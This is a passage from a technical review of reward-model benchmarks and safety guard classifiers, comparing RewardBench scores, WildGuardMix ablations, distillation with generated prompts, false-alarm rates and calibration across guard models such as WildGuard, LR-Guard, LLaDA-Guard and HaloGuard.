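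The Safety prompts come from CoCoNot, an existing 2024 collection of requests that a chatbot should not simply comply with. Malik and colleagues left out types of request where people disagree about the right behaviour, such as questions on subjective matters. GPT-4o judged the answers using separate criteria for each type of request, some of which allow a partial refusal, and the researchers checked every example by hand. Most newer chatbots declined correctly, so the team had to use deliberately unsafe models or simple jailbreaks to get wrong answers. In one example, a user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The right answer declines and explains the health risks, and the three wrong ones give instructions.

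Each Safety prompt in RewardBench 2 has one answer that declines and three that comply, so a reward model that always favoured refusals would score close to 100%. The same model would score 66.2% in the Safety category of the first RewardBench. A high Safety score on RewardBench 2 is therefore no evidence that a model avoids over-refusal.

### How far the scores fell

Malik and colleagues report both scores for 17 reward models that they trained themselves. The average is 76.8% on the first RewardBench and 56.6% on the second. The original Skywork model based on Gemma 2 27B fell from 93.8% to 75.8%. To allow for the lower chance level, one can rescale each score so that chance is 0 and a perfect result is 1:

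rescaled score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

This gives (0.938 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.876 on the first test and (0.758 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.677 on the second. The drop is 18.0 points before rescaling and 19.9 points after it, so the lower chance of guessing correctly does not explain it. Ties has a different chance level, but leaving it out only changes the second figure to 0.658.

This formula does not remove another effect of the format. The reward model fails a prompt if it scores any one of the three wrong answers above the right one. If its three comparisons were independent, it would have to win 91.2% of them to be right on 75.8% of the prompts, because 0.912³ = 0.758. If it instead reliably picked the right answer on some prompts and picked at random on the rest, it would win about 84%. Depending on the assumption, a fall from 93.8% to 75.8% corresponds to a loss of only about 3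 to 10 points on pairs. The new questions do seem harder, but by less than the 18-point fall suggests.

RewardBench 2 also provides another check on the Skywork overlap. If shared prompts had inflated the original model's score on the first RewardBench, that model should do worse than the cleaned one on new prompts. The original scored 75.8% and the cleaned model 75.3%, which again suggests that the overlap made little difference.

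Scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 have a correlation of 0.97 across the 17 reward models. Three of these models are deliberately poor, some because the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in training. Without these three, the correlation is still about 0.90. It is lower for reward models from other developers, which Malik and colleagues take as a possible sign that some of those developers tuned their models to RewardBench.

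### Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning

High accuracy matters only if it helps when people use the reward model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) describes accuracy on a fixed set of preferences as the common measure, and treats how well it predicts performance as an open question. Malik and colleagues tested this link in two ways.

The simpler use is best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks one. The researchers had Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each question from seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions, and had each of 113 reward models pick one. The average accuracy of the chosen answers correlated with the RewardBench 2 score at 0.87. The researchers chose a fairly weak chatbot because stronger ones got most answers right, which left the reward models little to choose between. The correlation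 may therefore be lower for stronger chatbots, which developers most want to improve.

The more demanding use is reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same chatbot with 17 reward models, using the reinforcement learning algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO). The chatbot averaged 54.1% over nine tests before PPO, and a version that Ai2 had trained directly on preference pairs averaged 60.3%. The table shows five of the 17 reward models, with all figures in percent.

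| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, both datasets | 85.9 | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu base, GPT-4o-judged pairs, high learning rate, three passes | 77.0 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu base, deliberately poor | 21.9 | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu base, Skywork pairs only | 88.3 | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base, both datasets | 88.9 | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

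The benchmarks identify bad reward models but are little help in comparing adequate ones. Nine reward models came from the same family as the chatbot and had trained on similar prompts. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8% to 68.5%, yet the chatbot scored between 59.5% and 60.7% with all nine.

Accuracy on the benchmark doesn't predict the PPO result when the reward model and the chatbot don't match. The best reward model for choosing among 16 answers used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as its base, and PPO with this model hardly improved the chatbot. Reward models trained only on Skywork data also did worse than expected from their scores, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the difference between the Skywork prompts and those used in PPO. Without the three deliberately poor models, the correlation between accuracy and the PPO result is about −0.7 for RewardBench 2 and −0.8 for the first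 RewardBench. The values are negative mainly because the mismatched models had some of the highest scores.

A plausible reason for the difference is that best-of-N selection leaves the chatbot unchanged, while PPO trains it to write whatever scores highly. The chatbot can then start to write answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the scores for such answers are less reliable. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model, instead of simply downloading the top-scoring model.

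An earlier experiment had cast doubt on high RewardBench scores. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that they checked against training results. Nine leading reward models each scored 16 answers by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers used these scores to build nine sets of preference pairs and trained a copy of Llama on each set with direct preference optimization, which uses fixed pairs and does not sample new answers during training. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the resulting chatbots.

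Chatbots trained with the two Skywork reward models had ratings of 1176 and 1173, about the same as the Llama model's 1178 before this training. The chatbot trained with the OffsetBias reward model reached 1200, although OffsetBias scored only 89.4% on RewardBench, compared with 92.5% and 93.8% for the Skywork models. Across all nine reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the chatbots' ratings. A mismatch of model families can't explain the smaller Skywork model's result, because it was built on the same Llama model that the researchers were training.

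Frick and colleagues' own benchmark did better. It includes 16,038 votes by real users and 2,555 prompts with answers that a program can check. Accuracy on the user votes was the best predictor, and the benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings. However, with nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared a dozen measures across a dozen subject areas. All nine reward models had high RewardBench scores, so the negative correlation does not show that RewardBench fails to tell good reward models from bad ones.

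Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's results in its weaker areas predicted the ratings better than its average did, presumably because training can exploit any weakness. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) objects more generally that accuracy counts every disagreement with the true preference as harmful, although errors differ in how they affect a chatbot's training.

### Leading scores and a test of changing preferences

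The version of Skywork-Reward-V2 based on Llama 3.1 8B has the highest RewardBench 2 score that Malik and colleagues list, 84.1%. It scores 98.4% on Focus and 96.7% on Safety, but 66.3% on precise instruction following. The general-purpose models on the list date from 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 at 76.5%, so the list doesn't show how the best models of late 2026 would score.

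RewardBench and RewardBench 2 are scored as if the same answer were best for everyone. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, test whether reward models can adapt to what a particular user wants. They had language models write four answers to each of 1,097 prompts, with differences in features such as formality and technical detail. For each answer, a language model then wrote a new prompt for which that answer is the best choice. For example, the new prompts about armed robbery include a request for a precise legal definition and a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

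The best reward model in this test was the version of Skywork-Reward-V2 based on Qwen3 8B. It ranked 69.97% of pairs correctly but picked the best of four answers only 49.16% of the time. Both formats used the same answers, so the gap shows how much the format alone can lower a score. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, the model's results are 0.40 and 0.32. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model that ranked all four answers at once, picked the best one 49.27% of the time.

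The ranking also depended on wording. Zhou and Li used three wordings of each prompt, all with the same meaning. The Skywork model gave the same ranking all three times for 57.95% of the prompts, and Qwen3-235B did so for only 16.34%. Language models generated the prompts and the answers. Zhou and Li did not check whether a high score leads to a better chatbot. The Safety part contains only harmless requests and excludes refusals, so it measures sensitivity to style, not the ability to recognise harm.

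### Reasons to keep using the first RewardBench

*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still reports results on the first RewardBench next to those on the second. One good reason to do so is that the older test allows comparison with work from before 2025. Even scores on RewardBench 2 are not automatically comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* leaves out Ties and uses 500 of the remaining 1,763 prompts to develop its method, so its averages differ from the official ones.

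Compute is a weaker reason, because both tests need much less of it than training a chatbot with each reward model. RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes to run on a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

The first RewardBench is most useful for weak models. Malik and colleagues' three deliberately poor models scored between 21.9% and 67.9%, clearly below the other 14, and also gave worse results than the nine well-matched models when used in PPO. Wu and colleagues' reward model scored about 70%, which is low enough for the test to still show progress. Above 90%, a gain of one or two points may come from training data built the same way as the test, or from repeatedly selecting models by their benchmark scores.

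## WildGuard and its successors: generated prompts and transfer between datasets

The safety pairs in Skywork's training data came from WildGuardMix. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced this dataset to train a guard model, also called WildGuard, and researchers were still training new guard models on it in autumn 2026. Language models wrote about 87% of its 86,759 training examples, so it is a far larger test of generated prompts than the 200 queries of Li and colleagues.

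### The parts of WildGuardMix

Each example is either a prompt alone or a prompt with one answer. The table sorts the examples by whether the prompt is harmful. It leaves out 3,501 generated examples that add difficult answers.

| Part | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Generated direct prompts | 22,575 | 8,948 |
| Generated disguised prompts | 20,267 | 20,089 |
| Prompts from real chats | 944 | 944 |
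| Prompts that people wrote for earlier datasets | 2,130 | 7,361 |

GPT-4 wrote each direct harmful prompt from a description of one of 13 kinds of harm and a narrower topic such as body shaming. It also wrote two kinds of harmless direct prompts. One kind contains alarming words, as in a question about how to "fire away with questions in a debate", and the other deals with sensitive but safe subjects. They serve the same purpose as matched safe/unsafe pairs, although GPT-4 did not write each harmless prompt to match a particular harmful one.

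A disguised prompt puts the real request inside a misleading frame. A language model rewrote harmful and harmless direct prompts in this form in almost equal numbers, so the disguise itself does not reveal whether a prompt is harmful. But 72% of the direct prompts are harmful, compared with only 27% of the examples that people wrote, so a classifier could again learn to associate machine-written prose with harm.

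The human-written part reuses Anthropic's data, with 6,000 harmless prompts from the helpfulness subset and 3,491 prompts that apparently all come from the red-team subset. GPT-4 labelled them one by one, marking about 39% of the 3,491 as harmless. Labelling by source, as Wu and colleagues did, would have marked all 3,491 as toxic. The 3,491 are not a random sample, so the harmless share of the whole red-team subset may differ, but it is unlikely to be negligible.

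### Answers, labels and checks

For 17,821 of the generated prompts, several language models wrote one answer that refuses and one that complies. GPT-4 then labelled whether the prompt was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal or harmful. Rao and colleagues recategorised examples whose labels did not match what they had asked for. They also had people label 500 examples. GPT-4's labels matched the human majority 92% of the time for prompt harm, 95% for refusal and 82% for answer harm.

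The labels on the prompts from real chats are less reliable because they come from OpenAI's moderation tool, which found only 11.7% of the toxic queries when Lin and colleagues first tested it on ToxicChat. Some of the 944 chat prompts labeled harmless are therefore probably harmful.

WildGuardMix also has a test set of 1,725 prompts with answers, which Rao and colleagues set aside from the generated parts. Three people labelled each item, and the majority label was used. Their agreement on prompt harm had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.55. The labels are better than those in the training data, but the same process generated the text, so a high score on this test is weak evidence of accuracy on prompts typed by real users.

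### Removing one part at a time

Rao and colleagues trained their guard model from Mistral 7B, then repeated the training four times with one part of the data missing. The table shows F1 for harmful prompts, in percent. The OpenAI set contains texts labeled for eight kinds of undesired content, and Aegis is a safety dataset from Nvidia.

| Training data | ToxicChat | OpenAI set | Aegis | HarmBench | WildGuard, direct | WildGuard, disguised |
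|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 70.8 | 72.1 | 89.4 | 98.9 | 91.7 | 85.5 |
| Without disguised prompts | 71.1 | 75.3 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 90.7 | 77.1 |
| Without generated direct prompts | 75.3 | 73.5 | 90.6 | 79.3 | 93.4 | 85.7 |
| Without real chats | 60.5 | 69.8 | 90.2 | 100.0 | 92.2 | 84.6 |
| Without human-written prompts | 71.5 | 71.1 | 79.4 | 99.4 | 88.5 | 84.8 |

Removing the 1,888 prompts from real chats, which make up 2% of the training data, lowers the ToxicChat score by 10.3 points. Removing the generated direct prompts, which make up more than a third of the data, raises it by 4.5 points. Each row seems to come from a single training run. A later study trained a similar model on the same data three times, and its ToxicChat scores varied by about one point. These two changes are therefore probably real, but the changes of less than a point in the other two rows probably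 are not.

The chat prompts may help so much because they closely resemble the ToxicChat test. Rao and colleagues drew them from two chat logs, one of them published by LMSYS, the group that ran the Vicuna demo behind ToxicChat. That log and ToxicChat share a style and a kind of user, and perhaps some messages. The human-written part is similarly linked to Aegis, since it includes the training prompts of the first Aegis dataset. Without the human-written part, the Aegis score falls by 10 points.

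Rao and colleagues conclude that every part is essential, largely because removing any part lowers the average over five public tests. But two of the five, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, contain only harmful prompts, so precision is always 100% and a classifier that flags everything gets a perfect score. Without the direct prompts, the guard model's F1 on HarmBench is 79.3%, which means it found 66% of the harmful requests, compared with 98% after training on everything. This is a real loss, but HarmBench cannot measure how many false alarms the extra sensitivity causes.

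The other three public tests, ToxicChat, the OpenAI set and Aegis, also contain harmless prompts. Average F1 on these is 77.4% with all the training data. It rises to 79.1% without the disguised prompts and to 79.8% without the generated direct ones, and falls to about 74% without either of the human parts. The generated prompts make the guard model better at catching explicit and disguised harmful requests, but slightly worse at separating harmful from harmless text in these three collections. Rao and colleagues do not report precision and recall, so it is unclear whether the guard model ranked prompts less accurately or simply flagged too many.

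### HarmAug: 100,000 more prompts for a small classifier

A guard model with 7 or 8 billion parameters is too large for a phone. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with 435 million parameters, to imitate the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. This is known as distillation, with the large model as the teacher and the small one as the student. The training loss has two equal parts:

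loss = ½ KL(teacher ‖ student) + ½ cross-entropy

The divergence penalises the student for departing from the teacher's probabilities, and the cross-entropy for departing from the dataset's labels. In tests, the student did best when the teacher's probabilities were either 0 or 1, which makes the divergence a second cross-entropy loss with the teacher's output as the label.

Lee and colleagues started from WildGuardMix and added 100,000 prompts generated by Gemma 1.1, a language model with 2 billion parameters. Each new prompt appears once with a refusal, once with a harmful answer and once without an answer. The teacher labels all three versions, so a prompt meant to be harmful is not automatically labeled harmful. For example, the teacher gave a score of only 0.002 to a prompt asking for a story about the moral implications of a surveillance technology. Li and colleagues did not check their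 generated queries this way.

The table gives scores in percent, with the spread over three runs. The average covers ToxicChat, the OpenAI set, HarmBench and WildGuard's own test.

| Training data | ToxicChat F1 | ToxicChat AUPRC | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 61.2 ± 1.3 | 68.4 ± 1.7 | 79.6 ± 0.6 |
| With random word changes | 59.6 ± 3.3 | 71.4 ± 1.2 | 81.6 ± 0.0 |
| With prompts from a rival generator | 62.6 ± 3.1 | 71.9 ± 2.5 | 80.5 ± 0.7 |
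| With HarmAug | 62.8 ± 1.4 | 75.5 ± 1.0 | 83.6 ± 0.6 |

The generated prompts raised AUPRC on ToxicChat by 7.2 points and F1 by only 1.7. They improved the ranking of the queries, but decisions at the fixed threshold improved much less. AUPRC rose by 9.2 points on the OpenAI set, hardly changed on HarmBench, and fell by 0.7 points on WildGuard's test. A clustering program found 65 groups of prompts in WildGuardMix before the addition and 332 after it. Adding variety seems to help most on text unlike the original training data.

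Randomly swapping, deleting and replacing words in the existing prompts gave 3.0 of the 7.2 points gained on ToxicChat and half of the gain on the four-test average, so some of the improvement does not require new prompts. When five other language models wrote the prompts, ToxicChat AUPRC ranged from 65.9% to 71.8%, and with one of them the student scored lower than it did without any added prompts. On the four-test average, four of the five beat random word changes by 0.3 to 0.6 points, and the fifth did worse than random changes. The main result comes from the best of the six generators, so a developer who uses a different one would probably see a smaller gain.

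The format of the training examples mattered more than any of this. When Lee and colleagues left out the versions without answers, average AUPRC fell to 76.3%, below the score without generated data. Both ToxicChat and the OpenAI set consist of texts without answers.

The student also beats its teacher, whose AUPRC on ToxicChat is only 48.2%. The labels in WildGuardMix explain part of this, since the student scores 68.4% without the new prompts. But the new prompts have only the teacher's labels and still help, presumably because the teacher classifies plainly harmful text well even though it ranks ToxicChat's queries badly. In six of the sixteen generated prompts that Lee and colleagues print, the generator added a comment on its own request, such as a note that it promotes harmful stereotypes. Real users don't write such comments, but a student could also learn the shortcut of treating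 them as a sign of harm.

### One model, three training sets

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, October 2026) compares whole datasets, whereas the ablations changed parts of one. Its guard model, LR-Guard, is based on Llama 3.1 8B and learns from a teacher model that writes an argument that a prompt is safe, then an argument that it is unsafe, and then a decision. LR-Guard compresses these three steps into 32 internal tokens, so it does not need to write out the arguments. The researchers trained one version on each of three datasets and tested every version on all three. The table shows F1 in percent, averaged over three runs.

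| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuard | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.00 | 82.91 | 70.38 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.28 | 88.87 | 69.25 |
| ToxicChat | 79.36 | 73.80 | 83.69 |

On each test, the version trained on the matching dataset scores highest, by 5.7 points on Aegis 2.0, 6.0 on WildGuard and 13.3 on ToxicChat. Runs differ by at most about one point, so these leads are not due to chance. On ToxicChat, the version trained on WildGuardMix, which is mostly generated, scores about the same as the one trained on Aegis 2.0. Their 1.1-point difference is too small to be certain with three runs each.

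F1 doesn't show which kinds of errors each version makes. The next table gives the share of harmful prompts found and, after the slash, the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged, for one of the three runs.

| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuard | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 90.3 / 16.5 | 87.9 / 17.9 | 86.2 / 4.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 94.1 / 40.1 | 86.6 / 6.1 | 90.6 / 5.3 |
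| ToxicChat | 72.2 / 12.4 | 62.6 / 6.6 | 85.4 / 1.4 |

The WildGuardMix version detects a larger share of the harmful prompts on ToxicChat than on its own test, and its false-alarm rate is slightly lower. But its F1 is almost 20 points lower on ToxicChat, because only 7% of the queries there are toxic, compared with about 44% of the WildGuard test prompts (inferred from the scores). Harmless ToxicChat queries outnumber toxic ones by 13 to 1, so a false-alarm rate of 5.3% produces 252 false alarms and 328 correct detections, for a precision of 57%. If 44% of the ToxicChat queries were toxic, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give an F1 of about 92%.

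These counts fit only if the researchers tested on all 5,083 queries in ToxicChat's test half, including the easy ones with automatic labels. The easy queries may make the false-alarm rate look too low. But even if all 252 false alarms fell on the 2,491 harmless queries with human labels, the F1 would still be 89% at WildGuard's share of harmful prompts. The drop from 88.87 to 69.25 is therefore not evidence that the guard model gets worse on real chats.

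Comparing versions on the same test avoids this problem. On ToxicChat, the version trained on ToxicChat finds 309 of the 362 toxic queries with 65 false alarms, while the version trained on WildGuardMix finds 328 with 252 false alarms. The main benefit of training on ToxicChat is fewer false alarms. On the WildGuard test, the ToxicChat version finds 63% of the harmful prompts, compared with 87% for the WildGuardMix version. The ToxicChat version had much less to learn from, as ToxicChat's training half contains 384 toxic queries.

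### Harmful share, definitions of harm and prompt style

Part of the false-alarm problem follows from the training data's balance. A classifier trained with cross-entropy learns how likely a text is to be harmful in a collection like its training set, and slightly more than half of the prompts in WildGuardMix are harmful. If the harmful and harmless texts stayed the same and only the harmful share fell from 50% to 7%, the odds of harm would have to change accordingly:

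new odds = old odds × 0.07 / 0.93

A text with a probability of 0.93, or odds of 13 to 1, would then have odds of 1 to 1, so the guard model should flag queries only above 0.93 instead of the usual 0.5. An operator can raise the threshold without retraining the model.

Different definitions of harm are harder to correct. The WildGuardMix version wrongly flags 40% of the harmless prompts in Aegis 2.0, and the share of harmful prompts cannot explain this because false-alarm rates do not depend on it. Two guard models from the first Aegis project show how much label policy alone can change scores. Annotators labeled ambiguous prompts "Needs Caution", which the Defensive model treats as harmful and the Permissive model treats as harmless. In tests by Rao and colleagues, the Defensive model scored 7.0 points higher than the Permissive model on WildGuard's test, 7.2 points lower on the OpenAI set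 and 3.0 points lower on ToxicChat. Neither policy is better on every test, because a model scores higher when its policy is closer to the test's labels.

WildGuardMix and ToxicChat also use different labels for some content. WildGuardMix counts copyright violations and misinformation as harmful, whereas ToxicChat's definition centres on offensive content and leaves the rest to its annotators. ToxicChat counts attempts to trick the chatbot as toxic, while WildGuardMix labels some 20,000 disguised examples "harmless". This last difference seems to matter little overall, since removing all disguised prompts changed WildGuard's ToxicChat result by only 0.3 points.

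Prompt style is the remaining possible explanation for why training on ToxicChat gives the best scores on it. ToxicChat's users typed short, careless messages, whereas GPT-4 writes complete sentences. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, ran the same three-way comparison with much smaller models. Their plain classifier with 304 million parameters scored 74.5% on ToxicChat after training on it, 61.2% after Aegis 2.0 and 59.3% after WildGuardMix, so the pattern does not depend on LR-Guard's size or its reasoning. They also found little similarity in wording between training and test sets, even within the same dataset, which makes repeated vocabulary an unlikely reason for the pattern. No paper in this group reports an experiment that would separate the effect of style from that of label policy, such as relabelling ToxicChat's queries under WildGuardMix's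 rules and testing again.

### Recall at very low false-alarm rates

One harmless query in twenty is too many for a deployed chatbot to block. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured how many harmful texts a guard model finds when it may wrongly flag at most 1%, 3% or 5% of the harmless ones. The study fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on data from GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

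With reasoning, this model was 92.6% accurate on ToxicChat. At the normal threshold, it found 88.4% of the toxic queries and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. At a false-alarm rate of 5% it found 74.3% of the toxic queries, at 3% it found 58.0%, and at 1% it found 27.3%. For 100,000 queries of which 7,000 are toxic, the model would catch about 6,190 toxic queries and block about 6,230 harmless ones at the normal threshold. At the 1% false-alarm rate, it would block 930 harmless queries and miss about 5,090 toxic ones.

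Recall falls this fast because the model is nearly certain even when it is wrong. To keep false alarms at 1%, the threshold must be above the scores of 99% of the harmless queries. If more than 1% of harmless queries score 0.99, the threshold must be higher than 0.99, and the model misses every toxic query that scores below it. To see how this certainty arises, Chegini and colleagues stopped models after each word of their reasoning and read off the probability of harm. In one example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without the fine-tuning raised its probability for a harmless ToxicChat query from 9% to 99% as it reasoned.

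Over nine safety tests, the fine-tuned model with reasoning found an average of 13.8% of the harmful texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Without reasoning, it found 40.0%, although its accuracy was lower. Combining the scores from both modes kept most of the advantages of each. Choosing between the modes by accuracy alone would therefore favor the one that misses more harmful texts when false alarms must be rare. The LR-Guard study doesn't report recall at such low false-alarm rates, so it is unclear whether compressed reasoning has the same weakness.

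### Calibration and harmless prompts with alarming words

Overconfidence also makes it hard to choose a threshold in advance. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tried to reduce overconfidence with LLaDA-Guard, which they trained on 40,000 examples from WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0. Instead of predicting the word "safe" or "unsafe", LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the prompt and measures how well it can restore them under each of the two labels:

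score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

The probability of harm is σ(score). A positive score means that the label "unsafe" fits the text better than "safe". Every hidden word contributes to the score, so a single alarming phrase should have less influence.

The table shows scores in percent for four guard models. PHTest consists of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

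| Guard model | ToxicChat AUPRC | ToxicChat F1 | Accuracy on PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 57.9 | 54.0 | 94.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 83.8 | 70.6 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 90.5 | 69.0 | 76.2 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.5 | 77.6 | 87.9 |

Qwen3Guard ranks ToxicChat's queries best but has a lower F1 than LLaDA-Guard at the standard threshold. Qwen3Guard's AUPRC of 90.5% implies that another threshold would give it an F1 of at least about 76%, so much of its apparent weakness comes from the threshold. LLaDA-Guard's average calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 8.8 points, compared with 13.8 for Qwen3Guard, and LLaDA-Guard made fewer errors with a confidence above 90%. Its probabilities are easier to use without adjustment, which helps operators who have no labelled data for setting a threshold.

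WildGuard wrongly flags 23% of the PHTest prompts, although WildGuardMix contains thousands of harmless prompts with alarming words. On XSTest, an older test of the same ability, WildGuard's F1 is 94.6%, the best of the 13 guard models that Lek and colleagues compared. Rao and colleagues had modelled these WildGuardMix prompts on XSTest's ten categories, such as figurative language and words with two meanings. WildGuard apparently learned these categories better than the general distinction between alarming words and harmful intent.

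The WildGuard paper's own trial of the model as a filter has a similar limitation. The filter reduced the success rate of attacks on an unprotected chatbot from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.0% to 0.4%. But the trial used only 250 harmless prompts, so 0.4% is a single refusal, and those prompts came from the same kind of generator as the training data.

PHTest contains no harmful prompts, so a classifier that never flags anything would score 100%. PHTest therefore needs to be paired with a second test. The largest version of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, scores 98.0% on PHTest, but its F1 on ToxicChat is 30.2%.

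### ToxicChat scores with and without ToxicChat training

Some published guard models learned from ToxicChat's training half and others never saw it. Their scores often appear in the same table.

| Guard model | Trained on ToxicChat | ToxicChat F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LR-Guard, ToxicChat version | Yes | 83.7 |
| ToxicChat-T5-Large | Yes | 82.2 |
| LatentGuard 8B | Yes, with other datasets | 81.2 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | No | 77.6 |
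| GuardReasoner 8B | Yes, with other datasets | 74.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | No | 70.8 |
| LR-Guard, WildGuardMix version | No | 69.3 |

ToxicChat's training and test halves are a random split of the same data, so a model trained on the training half can learn the label policy, the proportion of toxic queries and the typical queries before the test. Its test score estimates how well a classifier works for an operator who has already labelled thousands of queries from the same chatbot. That situation is realistic, and training on the training half is not contamination. But the score is weak evidence of performance on other chatbots, as the ToxicChat version of LR-Guard shows on the WildGuard test.

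When a model was not trained on ToxicChat, its score also depends on how well its definition of harm and its threshold happen to fit the dataset. That score is closer to what an operator without labelled data can expect. LLaDA-Guard's 77.6% is therefore stronger evidence of general ability than GuardReasoner's 74.8%, by more than the 2.8-point gap suggests. ToxicChat-T5-Large has only 770 million parameters, and it outscores guard models ten times its size mainly because of its training data.

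The same guard model can have different scores in different papers. WildGuard's F1 on ToxicChat is 70.8% in its own paper and 65.5% in Lee and colleagues' comparison. Llama Guard 2 scores 47.1% and 42.3% respectively in the same two papers. A likely cause is that Lee and colleagues included the automatically labelled queries, which can add false alarms but hardly any correct detections.

Li and colleagues reached 62.60% AUPRC with some 200 generated toxic queries. They did not train on ToxicChat, so the fair comparison is with guard models that never saw it either. DeBERTa trained on WildGuardMix alone reached 68.4%, probably on the test with the lower chance level, and WildGuard reached 83.8%. Li and colleagues' queries were remarkably effective for their number, but the resulting classifier ranks ToxicChat's queries clearly worse than guard models trained on tens of thousands of examples.

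## HaloGuard: a classifier trained on examples generated from written rules

HaloGuard is an open guard model for users' messages, made by the company Astroware. Astroware generated most of the 1.2 million prompts in its training set from a long document that divides allowed and forbidden requests into 2,940 narrow subjects, whereas WildGuardMix was based on 13 kinds of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (Sangameswaran, Preetham S and Lenin, 2026) describes the two versions of July 2026, which have 0.8 and 4 billion parameters and build on the open model Qwen3.5.

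The method comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The company wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of content to block and content to allow, and used a language model to generate examples of both. It then trained classifiers on these examples to stop Claude from helping with weapons of mass destruction. The first prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The team then expanded the list of harmless subjects, reset the thresholds and varied the data more, which cut the figure to about 1.74% under the same rules. A version that covers only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the successor flagged 0.05% of traffic, but the team had also redesigned the classifiers, so this drop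 does not show how much the data helped.

### From rules to prompts

Astroware's constitution has 46 parts. Twenty-nine each cover one kind of harm, such as fraud or violence, and describe both forbidden requests and similar ones that should be allowed. The other 17 cover ordinary subjects such as programming and daily life.

For each forbidden subject, the rules list words that harmful and harmless requests share, and the harmless uses that are easiest to mistake for it. The entry on arson gives "accelerant" and "ignition point" as shared words, and fire science lessons and campfire skills as harmless uses. The prompts then come about in five steps:

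1. The pipeline retrieves a real prompt on the subject from a public dataset, to serve as a model for length, tone and vocabulary.
2. In a single call, a language model writes a harmful prompt and a harmless twin in that style. The twin approaches the subject from one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history or journalism.
3. Further steps reword or reformat some prompts, treating harmful and harmless ones alike so that the format does not reveal the label.
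4. Filters remove refusals and empty texts. A model checks each prompt against the rules and rewrites those that have drifted, for example a harmless prompt that now contains usable instructions.
5. Language models translate the harmful prompts and their twins into 46 languages.

Each prompt is labeled safe or unsafe according to the side of the rules it was written for. The filters check that the label matches the text, but the paper reports no comparison with human judgments.

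The fifth step corrects an early mistake. At first, the team translated only the harmful prompts, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The team also used a second model to check that harmful prompts were still harmful after translation, but in a trial with Amharic it rejected 29 of 30 translations that were accurate. The team therefore turned this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

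The final dataset has 1,259,451 prompts, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a forbidden subject, and 17% are ordinary harmless prompts. About 37% are in English. A prompt, its twin and all their translations are kept together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a test prompt's twin could appear in training, and the classifier could score well by recognising the subject.

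### What a harmless twin does

Suppose the rule forbids fraud, and the generator writes this matched safe/unsafe pair:

- **Harmful:** "Write ten fake five-star reviews for my café."
- **Harmless:** "How do review sites spot fake five-star reviews of a café?"

Both texts go into the training set, with opposite labels, unlike the demonstration pairs of Li and colleagues. Without the harmless twin, the phrase "fake five-star reviews" would appear only in harmful prompts. A classifier that relied on that phrase alone could then give the first prompt a 0.99 probability of being harmful and have a loss of 0.01.

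When the twin is included, such a classifier has to give both prompts the same probability. If that probability is 0.99, the loss on the twin is 4.61 and the average loss is 2.31. The lowest average loss it can reach is 0.69, by giving both prompts 0.5, which is no better than guessing. To do better, the classifier must look beyond the shared phrase and distinguish a request for fake reviews from a question about how to detect them.

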